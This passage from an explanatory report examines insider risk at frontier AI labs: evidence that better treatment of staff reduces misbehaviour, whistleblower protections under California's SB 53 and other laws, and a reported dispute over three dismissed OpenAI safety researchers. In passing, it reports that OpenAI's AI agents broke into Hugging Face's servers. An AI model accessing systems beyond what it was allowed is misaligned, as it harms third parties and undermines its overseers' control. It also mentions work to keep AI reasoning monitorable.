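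Moore and colleagues began with three unnamed insiders who had deliberately harmed their organizations. Using public sources, they scored each person from −2 to +2 on support, engagement with the job and connection with colleagues. Support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. All three measures tended to fall as each case went on. But the researchers had chosen incidents involving disgruntled people, who were likely to think badly of their employers, so the cases can't show whether a contented believer would have scored the same way.

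Moore and colleagues then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for insider-threat specialists. Each respondent answered for a whole organization, estimating how supported its employees felt, how fairly it treated them and how often they misused its computers or data. There were 23 usable responses, of which only about a fifth were complete. They filled in the missing answers with plausible values generated by a statistical model.

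| Measure of treatment | Change in misbehaviour score for each extra point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational support | −1.04 | −2.71 to −0.41 |
| Organizational justice (fairness) | −0.35 | −0.78 to −0.12 |

On five-point scales, an organization that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misbehaviour. The interval is wide, so the true difference could be less than half or more than twice that.

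This result doesn't establish that support reduces misbehaviour. The same person supplied both scores, and a specialist who likes the company may rate everything about it favourably. The misbehaviour could also come first, if a company that has suffered several thefts brings in strict rules that its staff resent. Or bad managers might both upset staff and neglect security. Moore and colleagues accept that they have not shown cause, and that 23 volunteers from one network can't represent organizations in general. Their list of misbehaviour also included acts such as plagiarizing a colleague, which are very different from giving a model to a foreign government.

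They also built a simulation of an organization with about 1,000 employees, of whom about 150 are disgruntled at any time. Each year 0.2 percent of the disgruntled employees attack, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. If employees become disgruntled half as often and recover 50 percent more often, the number of incidents falls by half. Making employees happier is bound to help in this model, because only disgruntled employees ever attack. In Herbig's most recent group of American spies, disgruntlement was the main motive for ten of 67. A programme that stopped half of those ten and nobody else would have prevented about 7 percent of the cases. The benefit could be larger, because disgruntlement was a secondary motive for many others.

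### Better tests are hard to run

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on the same approach, presents the evidence as good enough to act on. It cites a 2021 follow-up survey of the same group of specialists, many of whom worried that heavy reliance on rules and monitoring would damage trust, reduce productivity and drive away valued staff. The survey collected opinions and didn't test whether better-treated employees stole less.

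An older study comes closer to testing cause. In 1990 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg reported on factories that had temporarily cut pay by 15 percent. Theft rose much less at the plant where managers explained the cut fully and apologetically than at the one where they announced it briefly and coldly. The cut was the same at both, so the explanation probably made the difference, although the plants may have differed in other ways. The study suggests that how a lab turns down an objection may matter almost as much as whether it does, though taking tools from a factory is a much smaller step than leaking model weights.

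Nobody is likely to run a proper trial on model theft, because insiders are rare and there are perhaps a dozen frontier labs in the world. Suppose a programme halved a lab's chance of having an insider over five years, from 4.9 percent at the middle rate used earlier to about 2.5 percent. Even if every insider were discovered, a researcher would need about 900 labs with the programme and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

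The recommended practices are sensible anyway. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* suggests confidential grievance procedures alongside penalties for breaking rules, investigations that look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and training for managers. It also advises employers to look for small groups of unhappy staff, which a good company-wide average can hide. One idea from Moore and colleagues, rotating jobs to build ties between employees, fits badly with keeping staff in separate compartments.

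### What AI staff can lawfully report

Several labs have their own procedures for raising concerns. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of it. A company can change its own policy, so legal protection matters too.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, is the first US state law written to protect whistleblowers at frontier labs. It bars labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

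SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would apparently not cover a risk of 49 deaths, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody knows yet how broadly courts will read that. An analysis by the California Assembly notes that legislators removed contractors from the bill, although labs often use them to test models. However, any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading public statement about safety.

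Federal law offers less protection. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect such reports. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider it the strongest proposal because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a catastrophe or a broken law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly the same protections and extended them to contractors. Congress had not passed either version by late August.

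The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects employees, contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation for a report. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The directive mainly helps people who work in the EU, so it does little for most staff in San Francisco.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Who can receive it |
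|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on dangers | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California labour law, including violations of SB 53 | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
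| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law as of August 2026) | AI employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | Government and people inside the company |

None of these laws protects someone who publishes model weights. The American laws cover reports to particular recipients, which don't include the public or a rival lab. The EU directive can protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the disclosure must still be necessary to reveal a breach, and publishing a full copy of a model almost never would be.

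An employee who worries about theft has some protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they guard unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". If a lab claims to have a two-person rule but doesn't apply it, any employee can report that to the state.

These laws protect staff who act on some of the convictions common in AI companies much better than others. Someone who fears that a model is dangerous has a reasonable chance of finding a protected way to report it. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so someone who objects to a Pentagon contract generally can't use its catastrophic-risk provision. It is also legal for a company to keep a model closed or to grow very powerful. People with these objections depend on the company's willingness to listen, or on open letters and resignation.

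### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The dispute is about how they handled sensitive information, and OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of taking model weights.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly explain what each person had done.

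The researchers' letter gives more detail. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak and colleagues say Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

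Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and they say the report damaged their own work.

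NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers think OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. OpenAI denies it. Outsiders can't settle this, because the company has published no evidence and the researchers are describing their own conduct. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing evidence, since explaining a breach can reveal the information the company is trying to protect. A lab can't exempt people from its rules just because they work on safety.

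The researchers also worry that colleagues are now afraid to disagree openly. They warn that if behaviour that was normal last month can lead to sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff to test this. Employees had disagreed openly before, since the letter mentions a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that 394 of them signed. If the remaining staff believe the three lost their jobs for raising concerns, some will stop raising their own, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

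California's SB 53 would not clearly have helped. It doesn't protect what an employee tells METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor a manager. The Institute for Law & AI notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation either. An employee who works with outside evaluators relies on the company's permission, which is why the letter asks OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also make it easier for the security team to spot improper contact.

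### What it costs to listen

Running a reporting channel takes some management time. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month and summarize reports for officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes an exception that withholds a report from any officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. Employers must also give all staff written notice of their rights each year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If a lab with 1,000 staff received 20 reports a year and each took 50 hours, handling them would take 1,000 hours, about half of one full-time job. Acting on a report could be a much larger burden, especially if it delays a model.

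Some internal reports will embarrass the company, but if managers never hear about a problem, the result may be worse, because the problem can reach a court or a newspaper first. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Well-run companies might attract more reports, so the reporting channel may not explain all of the difference.

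Retaliating against an employee can seem to cost a company little. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages. The employee may have much more to lose. Sayidali and colleagues describe Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024.

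Outside scrutiny conflicts more directly with confidentiality. According to the researchers' letter, Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. These evaluators would also be insiders, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit one. A lab can reduce the risk by letting them question models and interview staff without being able to copy weights, but they would still learn a good deal about its methods and weaknesses. If a lab refused them access, the public would have to rely on its word.

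### Could a channel shelter a bad actor?

An insider who expects to be caught might file a safety complaint first and then call any dismissal retaliation. Under California law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Records of somebody copying weights without permission should meet that test, but vague suspicion probably would not, so lawyers may tell a lab to wait while it gathers proof. Waiting is risky, which is a good reason to let security staff quickly suspend anyone's access to the weights, under rules that don't depend on who has complained.

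The laws also protect only the act of reporting. An engineer could warn the attorney general about a dangerous model and still face prosecution for sending its weights abroad. A professional spy would usually gain little from complaining, since it draws attention.

A malicious employee could also use an anonymous channel to accuse a loyal colleague. SB 53 requires only good faith to use the internal process, although it requires reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. The reports would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they describe the lab's faults and might reveal which employees are angry, so the lab should let very few people read them.

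A well-known official channel could also make it harder for foreign agents to recruit employees. An agent posing as a journalist or campaigner is more convincing to an employee who doesn't know where else to take a concern. Staff who know which officials and lawyers they can safely approach can more easily recognize that a stranger who insists on receiving internal files is suspicious.

If security staff used complaints as a list of suspects, employees would stop using the complaint channel once they found out. The list would also be of very little use, because people who report concerns openly are unlikely to resemble Philby or Montes. The lab could let investigators see a report when it describes a theft, and otherwise withhold the names.
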